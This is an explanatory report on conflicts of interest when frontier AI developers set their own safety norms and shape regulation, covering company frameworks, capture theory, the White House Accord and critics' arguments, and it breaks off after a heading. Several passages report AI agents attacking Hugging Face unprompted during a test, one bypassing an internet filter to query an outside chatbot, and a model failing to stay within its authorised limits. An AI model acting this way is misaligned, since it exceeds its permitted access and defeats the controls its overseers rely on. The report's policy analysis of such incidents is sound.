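# Conflicts of interest when AI developers set their own safety norms and help write regulation

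## Who sets safety norms for frontier AI, and what counts as a conflict of interest

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Many researchers and governments worry that these models could do severe harm, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, or escaping their operators' control. A safety norm is any rule of conduct meant to prevent such harm, from a company's internal policy to an act of parliament. The developers wrote most of the safety norms they now follow, run most of the tests those norms call for, and decide what to do about the results. They also advise legislators on the laws that would bind them, and they or their executives donate to political campaigns.

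The practice of AI developers setting their own safety norms took shape in 2023. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, and a few days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. In September, Anthropic published the first safety framework, a policy that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such frameworks.

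Company staff were also writing about regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) has 24 authors, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though it notes that their employers do not necessarily endorse it. It calls self-regulation an important first step that would probably not protect the public well enough. It proposes standards developed with many parties, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers are doing, and enforcement powers, possibly including licences to deploy the most advanced models. The paper shows that people inside the companies sometimes ask for more regulation, though sceptics may suspect that large companies like licences because small companies cannot get them.

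### Who writes, checks and enforces

The table gives a rough picture as of October 2026. "Checks" means finding out whether a developer has done what the norm requires.

| Kind of norm | Who writes it | Who checks it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The developer | The developer's own staff, sometimes with outside testers it invites | The developer's management and board |
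| Industry standard | Developers jointly, for example in the Frontier Model Forum | Mostly each developer for itself | Nobody with legal power |
| Voluntary pledge to a government | Companies and officials together | Mostly the developer; the White House Accord of September 2026 adds outside auditors | Nobody with legal power |
| State law (California's 2025 act on frontier AI) | The legislature, but each large developer writes the framework that the act makes it publish | The developer, which must report serious incidents to the state | The state's attorney general, through civil penalties |
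| EU law (the AI Act) | The European Parliament and the Council | The developer, which must evaluate its own models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | The European Commission, through the AI Office |

In all five rows, the developer does most of the initial checking. The two laws differ from the rest mainly in the last column, because under them a public authority can impose a penalty if it learns that something went wrong.

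In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, legal researcher Caputo (2024) traced who answered to whom under OpenAI's framework as it stood in October 2024. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer a case to the company's leaders and could recommend safeguards. The leaders then decided, and the board could overrule them. But the chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, their membership rotated every year, and nothing in the framework protected them from dismissal. The board depended on the team and the group for its information, so the chief executive controlled who sat on the bodies that were supposed to give the board an independent view of the chief executive's decisions. Caputo did not claim that anyone had abused this arrangement.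 He criticized its structure, and the term "conflict of interest" refers to structural problems of this kind.

### Conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished primary from secondary interests. The primary interest is whatever a professional's role obliges him or her to put first, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, typically money. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgements about the primary one. Thompson added in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2004) that secondary interests are usually legitimate and may even be a necessary part of professional practice.

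The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, written by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, built on this but replaced "tends to" with a weaker condition. A conflict exists if the circumstances create a risk of undue influence, whether or not that influence ever occurs. Saying that a company has a conflict of interest therefore describes its situation and doesn't accuse anyone there of bad faith. The committee gave two purposes for conflict-of-interest rules, protecting the integrity of judgement and sustaining public confidence in it. It concentrated on money because money is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, and did not claim that money corrupts more.

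Applying the idea of a conflict of interest to AI companies takes some care. Doctors have a recognised duty to their patients, whereas companies are expected to seek a profit for their owners. A carmaker that argues against a stricter emissions rule has an interest in the matter, but it is hard to say what duty of impartial judgement it has neglected. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* does apply the concept to organisations as well as individuals, provided they have a decision-making role from which they could improperly benefit. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* offers a better test for AI, which is whether others rely on the person's or institution's decisions.

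By that test, frontier developers often have a conflict of interest. When a company concludes that a new model is safe enough to release, its customers and most governments rely on that conclusion because few of them can repeat the tests. The primary interest is public safety, and the secondary interests are revenue, market share and the prestige of being first. Some developers have also explicitly taken on the primary interest. OpenAI's founders set it up for the "benefit of all humanity", and Anthropic created a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to keep it to a similar purpose. The conflict is milder when a company's lobbyist argues openly for the company's position, since legislators can discount what they hear, but it becomes serious again if they have no other source of expertise.

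Some hard choices at AI companies are not conflicts of interest. Suppose a developer delays a model that could speed up medical research because the model might also help someone make a weapon. The reasons for releasing it and for delaying it both concern the public good. The National Academies committee calls this kind of clash between two primary interests a conflict of obligation, and removing the profit motive would not resolve it.

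Companies often respond that they should be judged on their decisions, not their finances. Doctors had made the same argument to the committee, which replied that most people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and that those who can may not be able to until the damage has happened. Many decisions are also close calls, with plausible reasons on each side, and acceptance depends on trust in whoever decided. Sincere people may still be biased, since the research the committee reviewed suggests that even small gifts can sway people who do not notice the effect. This reply seems to fit AI quite well, but it only supports safeguards around the decision. It does not establish whether somebody outside the company would decide better. Outsiders have secondary interests too, such as academic reputation or a campaign group's need to raise funds.

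### Bias, corruption, lobbying and capture

People use "conflict of interest", "bias", "corruption" and "lobbying" as if they meant the same thing. Suppose a developer tests a model for its ability to help with weapons-making, and the result is ambiguous. The company had a conflict of interest before anyone saw the result, because it earns money only if it releases the model. Staff who then read the result as a pass because they want to launch are showing bias. An executive who pays an official to accept that reading is engaging in corruption. A company that tells a legislative committee, under its own name, that the test is too strict to be written into law is lobbying, which is legal and often informative. *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls industry participation an important part of the policy process but warns that it can lead to regulatory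 capture.

The idea that industries capture rules and the agencies behind them is usually traced to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry generally acquires its regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler thought established firms most want the state to control the entry of new rivals, since a cash subsidy would only attract more firms to share it. His plainest example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then licensed US airlines and had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938.

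Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think scholars after Stigler diagnosed capture too easily. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly steering regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A rule that benefits an industry does not prove capture, because a good rule, a mistake or a coincidence can have the same effect. They think the airline board comes closest of any American case to meeting their standard, but say that even there proof of the industry's role remains elusive.

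Carpenter and Moss draw two distinctions that matter for AI. Capture is strong if the public would be better off with the regulation repealed or wholly replaced, and weak if the regulation still does some net good but less than it should. Evidence that developers shaped an AI law somewhat in their favour would therefore not be a reason to repeal it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish the capture Stigler described, in which established firms obtain rules that keep newcomers out, from corrosive capture, in which firms weaken rules or their enforcement to cut their own costs. Some critics accuse AI developers of the first kind, and others accuse them of the second.

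### From self-regulation to direct public regulation

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, set out four options in *Identifying appropriate regulatory solutions* (2008). The first is no regulation, where markets and good company practice are enough. Under self-regulation, an industry collectively runs its own scheme without formal oversight by a public authority. Under co-regulation, industry and public authorities run the scheme together, and the authorities usually keep legal powers in reserve. Under statutory regulation, public bodies define and enforce the rules.

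A single company's safety framework would hardly count as self-regulation on Ofcom's scale, because the industry does not administer it collectively. It is closer to corporate good practice, which Ofcom classes as "no regulation". People who write about AI generally use "self-regulation" more loosely, for any case in which an industry or a company writes, monitors and enforces its own rules, and this report does the same from here on. Co-regulation means that industry writes or applies rules under a public authority that can approve, change or enforce them. California's act is a fairly clear example, since the company writes the framework and the state can penalise the company for breaking it. The EU's AI Act is nearer to direct public regulation, although it too leaves much of the testing to developers. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes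 the planned authority as modelled on the body that polices US stockbrokers. The authority could turn out to be either self- or co-regulation, depending on whether a government agency gets power over it.

Ofcom also found that self-regulation is most likely to work when the industry as a whole wants the problem solved and its likely solution matches what the public legitimately needs, and that it is unlikely to work when individual companies gain by staying out of the scheme or by joining and then breaking the code. Ofcom counted the Internet Watch Foundation, which gets abusive images of children taken down, as a success. No internet company gains customers by hosting those images. Conditions look less favourable for frontier AI, because every developer would suffer from a catastrophe that turned the public against the technology, yet each also gains by releasing its model before the others.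 Defenders and critics of the arrangement disagree, among other things, about how far the shared fear of a catastrophe offsets the pressure to release first.

### What "external" can mean

Nearly everyone in the debate favours some outside involvement, but they agree partly in wording only, because "external" can mean outside the company, not paid by it, or outside the industry. One person may meet some of these conditions but not others. A testing firm hired by a developer is outside the company but paid by it. An engineer at a rival developer is outside the company and not paid by it, but belongs to the industry and may share its views on what counts as reasonable. A university professor works outside the industry but may depend on a developer's research grants.

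Even if a company doesn't pay its advisers, it can choose agreeable ones and drop difficult ones. "External participation" therefore means here that people whom developers neither employ nor choose have a real part in setting or checking safety norms. A third-party audit by a firm that the developer selects and pays may be worth having, but it doesn't meet this definition.

### Three positions

CNA's September 2026 story *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* covered each of the main positions. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He wanted industry to provide most of the funding so that the body could afford first-rate staff and enough computing power. This fits the view that developers should lead because they have the knowledge and the means. Senator Bernie Sanders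 wanted "binding international safety rules, not voluntary standards from the industry", which fits the view that developers cannot be trusted to judge norms that cost them money. Aidan Gomez, who heads the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. He accused the big American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

These views partly overlap. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume both that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest. They conclude that the law should set broad principles, developers should work out how to meet them, and regulators and third parties should watch closely. The two critical views are harder to combine. OpenAI and others argued against SB 1047, the California bill on frontier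 AI that the governor vetoed in 2024. Their opposition supports the concern about weak rules but, at least for that bill, counts against the theory that big developers want strict rules to keep rivals out.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for letting developers lead depends on how much they know that a regulator could not learn in time, and on whether national security justifies limiting the discussion to a few companies and officials. Sanders's side must show that self-regulation has a poor record in other dangerous industries, and that auditors who depend on developers' fees are lenient with them. Gomez's charge holds only if the largest developers deliberately shaped the rules in a way that burdens their rivals more than themselves. Both groups of critics must also show that a workable form of outside participation would produce better norms than the developers do now.

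## The case for letting developers lead

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the fullest arguments for letting developers lead. They think developers should go first because they know the systems best and can act quickly, and that governments should then turn what works into law. Neither claims that AI companies should set safety norms alone or permanently. OpenAI wrote in its June policy blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules". By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

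### Knowledge and speed

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that developers themselves create or prevent much of the danger. In his view, whether a criminal can use a model for a cyberattack depends on which safeguards its developer built and how it tested them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trained it and how well its staff can see what is happening inside it. Developers make these choices while a model is still in training, before officials have a product to inspect.

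Developers also hold much of the evidence. OpenAI considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, possibly the most important frontier safety issue of the coming decade, but says policymakers have little visibility into how far it has gone. Anyone writing a rule about it would have to start by asking the developers. Anthropic uses a related argument to justify building frontier models at all. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave the work to less careful companies.

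A simpler argument is that AI advances faster than legislatures can act. In June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In four years, he wrote, models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In September, in a passage that appears in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wrote that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly", and concluded that companies should agree on standards while the legislative work goes on. Anthropic's conduct gives some support to this. It promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company and had started working with them by November, which is less time than most legislatures would need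 to draft a bill.

But speed helps only while a company wants to tighten its norms. The company can loosen them just as quickly, without a vote or a public hearing. Laws are slow to change, which is a drawback when the technology changes, but it is also partly why people can rely on them.

### From company practice to law

Defenders also argue that legislators can base laws on company norms. A legislature that starts from nothing may demand a test that nobody can run or choose a threshold that is soon out of date. If several companies have followed a rule for two years, legislators can find out what it costs and where it fails. Safety frameworks are a fairly good example, since companies had published them voluntarily for two years before California made them compulsory for large developers.

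OpenAI wants to repeat the process at the federal level through what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states try out rules and Congress adopts the ones they have in common. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that measures in California, New York and Illinois were already converging on a common baseline. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match legal requirements in California and the EU. Its older safety framework also contains internal practices that go beyond the law, and on the stepping-stone view these are a trial run for the next round of legislation.

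This is a good argument about feasibility, but it does little to show whether a norm is strict enough. Companies tend to adopt practices they can live with, so a law that copies those practices will omit whatever the companies left out. Voluntary norms may also reduce the pressure on legislators to act. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum similarly complained to reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding another institution. In October 2026, the Associated Press judged that the United States was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier (*AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, KQED, 2026). Voluntary norms may not have caused this, since President Trump opposes legislation anyway, but it is a reason not to assume that a law will follow once companies have set an example.

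### The cost of being careful alone

If a developer holds back a model for two months of extra tests while its rivals release on schedule, it loses customers, and the public is still exposed to the rivals' less tested models. If every developer waits two months, none of them loses customers to the others by waiting. A shared standard therefore lets companies take precautions that each would find hard to take alone.

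Amodei thinks competition can sometimes push companies towards responsible practices too, and calls this a "Race to the Top". His main example is recruitment. Many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He is an executive describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures. This pressure also seems more likely to work for cheap and visible practices than for ones that delay a profitable product. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that job candidates may name whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to set the example, and Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

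The two-month example also has the weakness that Ofcom found in self-regulation, since each company gains by breaking the agreement while the others keep it. The argument for a common standard is sound, but it supports a binding standard at least as well as one that developers run themselves. Amodei seems to accept this, since his plan depends on governments at several points.

### Amodei's three steps

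Amodei set out that plan on 12 September 2026. Two developments had persuaded him that preventing harm now required slower progress. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that did not call for an attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Other experts could reasonably put the risk lower.

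Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competing companies and would need government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The steps need not happen strictly in that order.

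Amodei does not want to halt training. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would allow much more work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He also expects a coordinated slowdown to give developers this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That makes the plan easier for companies to accept. For the same reason, the plan would do little to weaken Anthropic's position against rivals, at least if everyone joins.

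His November essay was more specific about law, proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and govern the general pace of frontier AI. He described Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following such a law before it exists.

Anthropic had already proposed binding rules in June. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company noted that its proposals went beyond California and New York law by adding regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents to an agency within 15 days. The rules would also include civil penalties for false statements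 and the authority to block risky models. Congress could override state laws only with a federal regime at least as strict. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to request these rules, although a strict rule can still suit the company that proposed it.

### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI's blueprint came out at a useful moment. The White House had issued an executive order on AI the day before, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders that week, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint.

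The blueprint would require developers to evaluate severe risks, publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Companies that broke the rules would face enforceable consequences, and liability for severe harm would remain. In exchange, the federal law would override state laws on the same frontier risks.

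Much of the plan depends on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the US Commerce Department that already has agreements with developers to test some models before release. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent, fund it properly and let it hire technical staff quickly. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, the most capable models would need a CAISI evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

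The deadline has a reasonable purpose, since an overworked office could otherwise hold up a harmless product for months. But it also means a government could weaken the system by underfunding CAISI, and developers would lose nothing if it did.

In September OpenAI pressed harder for mandatory national rules. ETV Bharat reports that Lehane called on the US government to set formal safety standards and establish a regulatory body. Stan reported that Altman also told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and that he asked for national and international standards. A regulator would depart significantly from the June blueprint if it could stop a release, but not if it could only evaluate and recommend.

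### A standards authority without government oversight

While asking for laws, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also planning their own standards body. The idea grew out of Hassabis's July proposal for an American testing organisation. He wanted that organisation to have US government backing, either as a public-private partnership or as a self-regulator like the stockbrokers' Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

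Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the group by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). It does not seem to have launched by early December 2026.

The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they dropped the idea after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's story, adds that Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had publicly opposed the order. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. On this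 account, the companies went without oversight after trying and failing to get it, which matters for judging their motives.

SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out what the companies' existing promises require in practice and accredit auditors. The working group had not settled whether SAFA should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. The group did not expect SAFA to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but it might add them later if their models became capable enough. Nobody had said what SAFA could do to a member that broke its rules. FINRA can fine and expel brokers, and it answers to the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. Without such penalties or federal oversight, SAFA would be more like a Frontier Model Forum with a larger staff than like FINRA.

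### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a joint commitment with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is closer to Zuckerberg's view than to Amodei's. The commitment has four layers of control, which Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes at length. CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that officials met the same companies on 3 December, with SpaceX in xAI's place, and set dates.

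| Layer | What each company promises | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not break into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
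| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure the company fixes problems | "Will aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

If a signatory fails to do any of this, it faces no legal penalty. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump said he thought it was "morally binding", Alaska Native News reported. A company that failed to comply would risk embarrassment and perhaps some customers. It might also strengthen the case for legislation, since the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

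Outsiders might also struggle to detect a failure. The auditor reports to the company's own board committee, and none of the four layers requires a report to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after quite different tests. The wording on the board committee is even weaker. A company need only aim to hold a meeting by the end of January, so one that misses the date has arguably still met its commitment.

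The accord shows one advantage of the voluntary route. Meta and Nvidia signed it even though their chief executives had opposed new regulation, and both now have a date by which they are supposed to hire an outside auditor. Amodei and his allies probably could not have got Congress to require that in the same two months.

### From knowing most to deciding

Even if developers know the most about their models, it doesn't follow that they should decide what is safe enough. Suppose a developer's staff estimate that a new model would add a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a deadly attack but also speed up the search for new drugs. Their expertise is a strong reason to consult them about both estimates, but it gives them no special authority on whether the public should accept that risk for that benefit, particularly when most of the people at risk are not customers and never agreed to take the risk.

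The leaders of these companies largely accept the point. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology, and OpenAI writes that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August but still chairs Google DeepMind. He said in December that deep questions about AI's impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the head of the company that is winning the race should set its pace.

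The government knows more than developers about some risks. OpenAI's blueprint lists US government resources that no company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A developer may know best what its model can explain about a pathogen, but an intelligence agency knows more about who is trying to obtain one. A regulator also doesn't need to know as much as the company it regulates. Drug regulators, for example, make the manufacturer produce evidence and then judge whether it is good enough.

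The defenders' best reply is that judging the evidence also takes skilled people, and no public body has enough of them yet. ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt whether CAISI has the expertise or money to examine the most complex models, and some members of the SAFA working group apparently agree. They have an interest in saying so, but OpenAI's long list of what CAISI still needs suggests that the shortage is real. If an agency had the power to block models but couldn't yet test them properly, it might delay harmless ones and approve dangerous ones, and its approval would give people false reassurance.

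This reply justifies leaving decisions with developers for now, but it weakens as the public body improves, so it fits Anthropic's proposals better than OpenAI's. Anthropic would write authority to block risky models into the law. Under OpenAI's blueprint, developers would keep the final decision even after CAISI became fully capable, so CAISI's present weakness cannot be the reason. OpenAI argues instead that many sources of expertise are better than a single gatekeeper, and that mandatory checks should not discourage gradual release. These arguments support having several evaluators and a quick process, but not giving the final decision to the company that wants to sell the model.

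## The case that developers cannot judge their own safety norms

Some critics think developers should not have the final say even while public bodies are short of skilled people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Customers, governments and the public rely on developers' judgement of what is safe.
2. Revenue, valuation and rivalry reward developers for looser norms, or for adopting strict ones later.
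3. Nobody outside a developer can overrule its judgement.
4. People judge unreliably under this kind of pressure, even when they are sincere.
5. Therefore somebody outside the company must hold part of the decision.

No single author sets out the argument in this form, and the people who hold it stress different parts. Two former OpenAI directors, Toner and McCauley (2024), write in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of federal antitrust enforcement, are more concerned about the lack of outside control. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), they object that the important decisions about AI are made by a handful of people who answer mainly to themselves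 and their shareholders. They write that "Power does not regulate itself" and call for an expert federal agency to set the rules.

In an opinion article written just after the White House Accord, Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission until 2025, warned against handing control to executives whose "financial conflicts led us here in the first place". She suggested mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest AI companies. She described Amodei's plan as letting companies police themselves, which is a little unfair because he also asked for binding law.

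Few people dispute that others rely on the developers. This reliance extends to decisions about how much harm is acceptable. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quotes Altman telling Politico in October that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. The other premises are more open to dispute.

### The OpenAI board dispute

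Toner and McCauley drew their conclusion from OpenAI, which they think had the best chance of any company of governing itself. OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge and had a mandate to protect the original mission. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had been "not consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, nearly hired much of the company's staff. Within days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

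They lost the dispute, so they have their own reasons for blaming the structure. In addition, the board publicly complained about Altman's honesty with directors, not about a particular safety norm. The episode is therefore weak evidence that profit defeated a decision about safety, but much better evidence that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can be unable to use it when staff and investors object. Caputo adds that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers had left by October 2024, though their reasons may have varied.

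### Whether money rewards looser norms

A developer collects the revenue from a new model but bears only part of the damage if the model causes a disaster. The National's *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new* (2026) compares this to the factories that economist Arthur Pigou studied a century ago, where the owners kept the profits while the smoke drifted over other people's homes. Competition makes the problem worse. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, Wheeler and Levin predict a "race to the bottom" without enforceable standards that apply to everyone.

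Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is probably the critics' best example. The first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, promised to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that promise, as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

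Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its main justification was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, and Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the announcement, gives as another reason that the highest levels called for protecting models from theft by hostile states, which the research organisation RAND had concluded companies could not yet do without help from national security agencies. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it publishes goals and grades its own progress on them.

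The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks it was more honest to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later, but objects that Anthropic now relies on its own view that the benefits of a release exceed the risks. An Anthropic employee replied to such criticism in a personal post, also called *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee wrote that the policy had always allowed for revision and that Anthropic had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge of a broken promise, but it also means that the pledge was weakest when competition made it hard to keep.

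Anthropic's explanation is in effect the critics' own claim, that competition puts developers with strict norms at a disadvantage. This doesn't show that Anthropic acted out of greed, because a company that cared only about safety might also decide that pausing alone would achieve little. Anthropic's later requests for binding rules are consistent with that motive. But a company that cared only about revenue would have made the same revision, so outsiders can't tell whether safety or revenue mattered more, and the insiders who weighed them had a stake in the result.

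OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 suggests otherwise. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in another training run bypassed an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

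About a week later, Reuters published *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI had planned to release the model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October, but it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving it presumably cost OpenAI sales, and Bloomberg reported the same week that the company was trying to raise at least $30 billion from investors.

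These decisions to pause are evidence against the view that developers always put money first. They are weaker evidence that developers can be trusted to judge their own safety norms, because the pauses followed security incidents that were embarrassing and partly public. OpenAI also kept control over when to resume training, which it said it would do once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

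### Why safety does not always pay

GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates an objection to the critics, which is that developers have a commercial reason to make their models safe. Few businesses want an AI agent that acts outside its instructions, so a developer that fixes this problem also improves its product. The objection holds for harms that customers would suffer themselves, but is much weaker for harms to other people. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon may be just as useful to an accountant as one that couldn't, and the accountant is unlikely to pay extra for the safer one.

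Liability should make companies pay for harm to strangers too. Khan points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection laws already apply to AI companies, and that several judges have let lawsuits go forward. She argues that executives can also be personally liable. But courts mostly act after the harm, and victims must show who caused it. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit deters less for the largest disasters, which are the main concern of safety frameworks.

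The developers' shared fear of a public backlash gives them a reason to watch each other, but this check has a similar limit. The Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), by an adviser to the nuclear industry's own safety institute, argues that self-regulation has worked elsewhere because companies feared both a shared backlash and harsher government rules. The author doubts that the US government can still credibly threaten such rules. Khan cites Meta, which began several self-governance schemes around 2018. She thinks they were meant to keep regulators away, and says jury trials have since revealed that the company hid evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers.

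Defenders can also point out that developers' staff would die in a catastrophe like everyone else. This gives staff a strong reason to avoid reckless decisions, but unlike most people, they can also profit from taking the risk. Suppose a release gives every person an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and an employee would pay $1,000 to avoid that risk. If the release adds $100,000 to the value of her shares, she gains on balance. A stranger who would also pay $1,000 but owns no shares bears the same risk without that gain. Employees who find the risk unacceptable can resign, but that leaves the decision to people who worry less.

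### Whether anyone can overrule a developer

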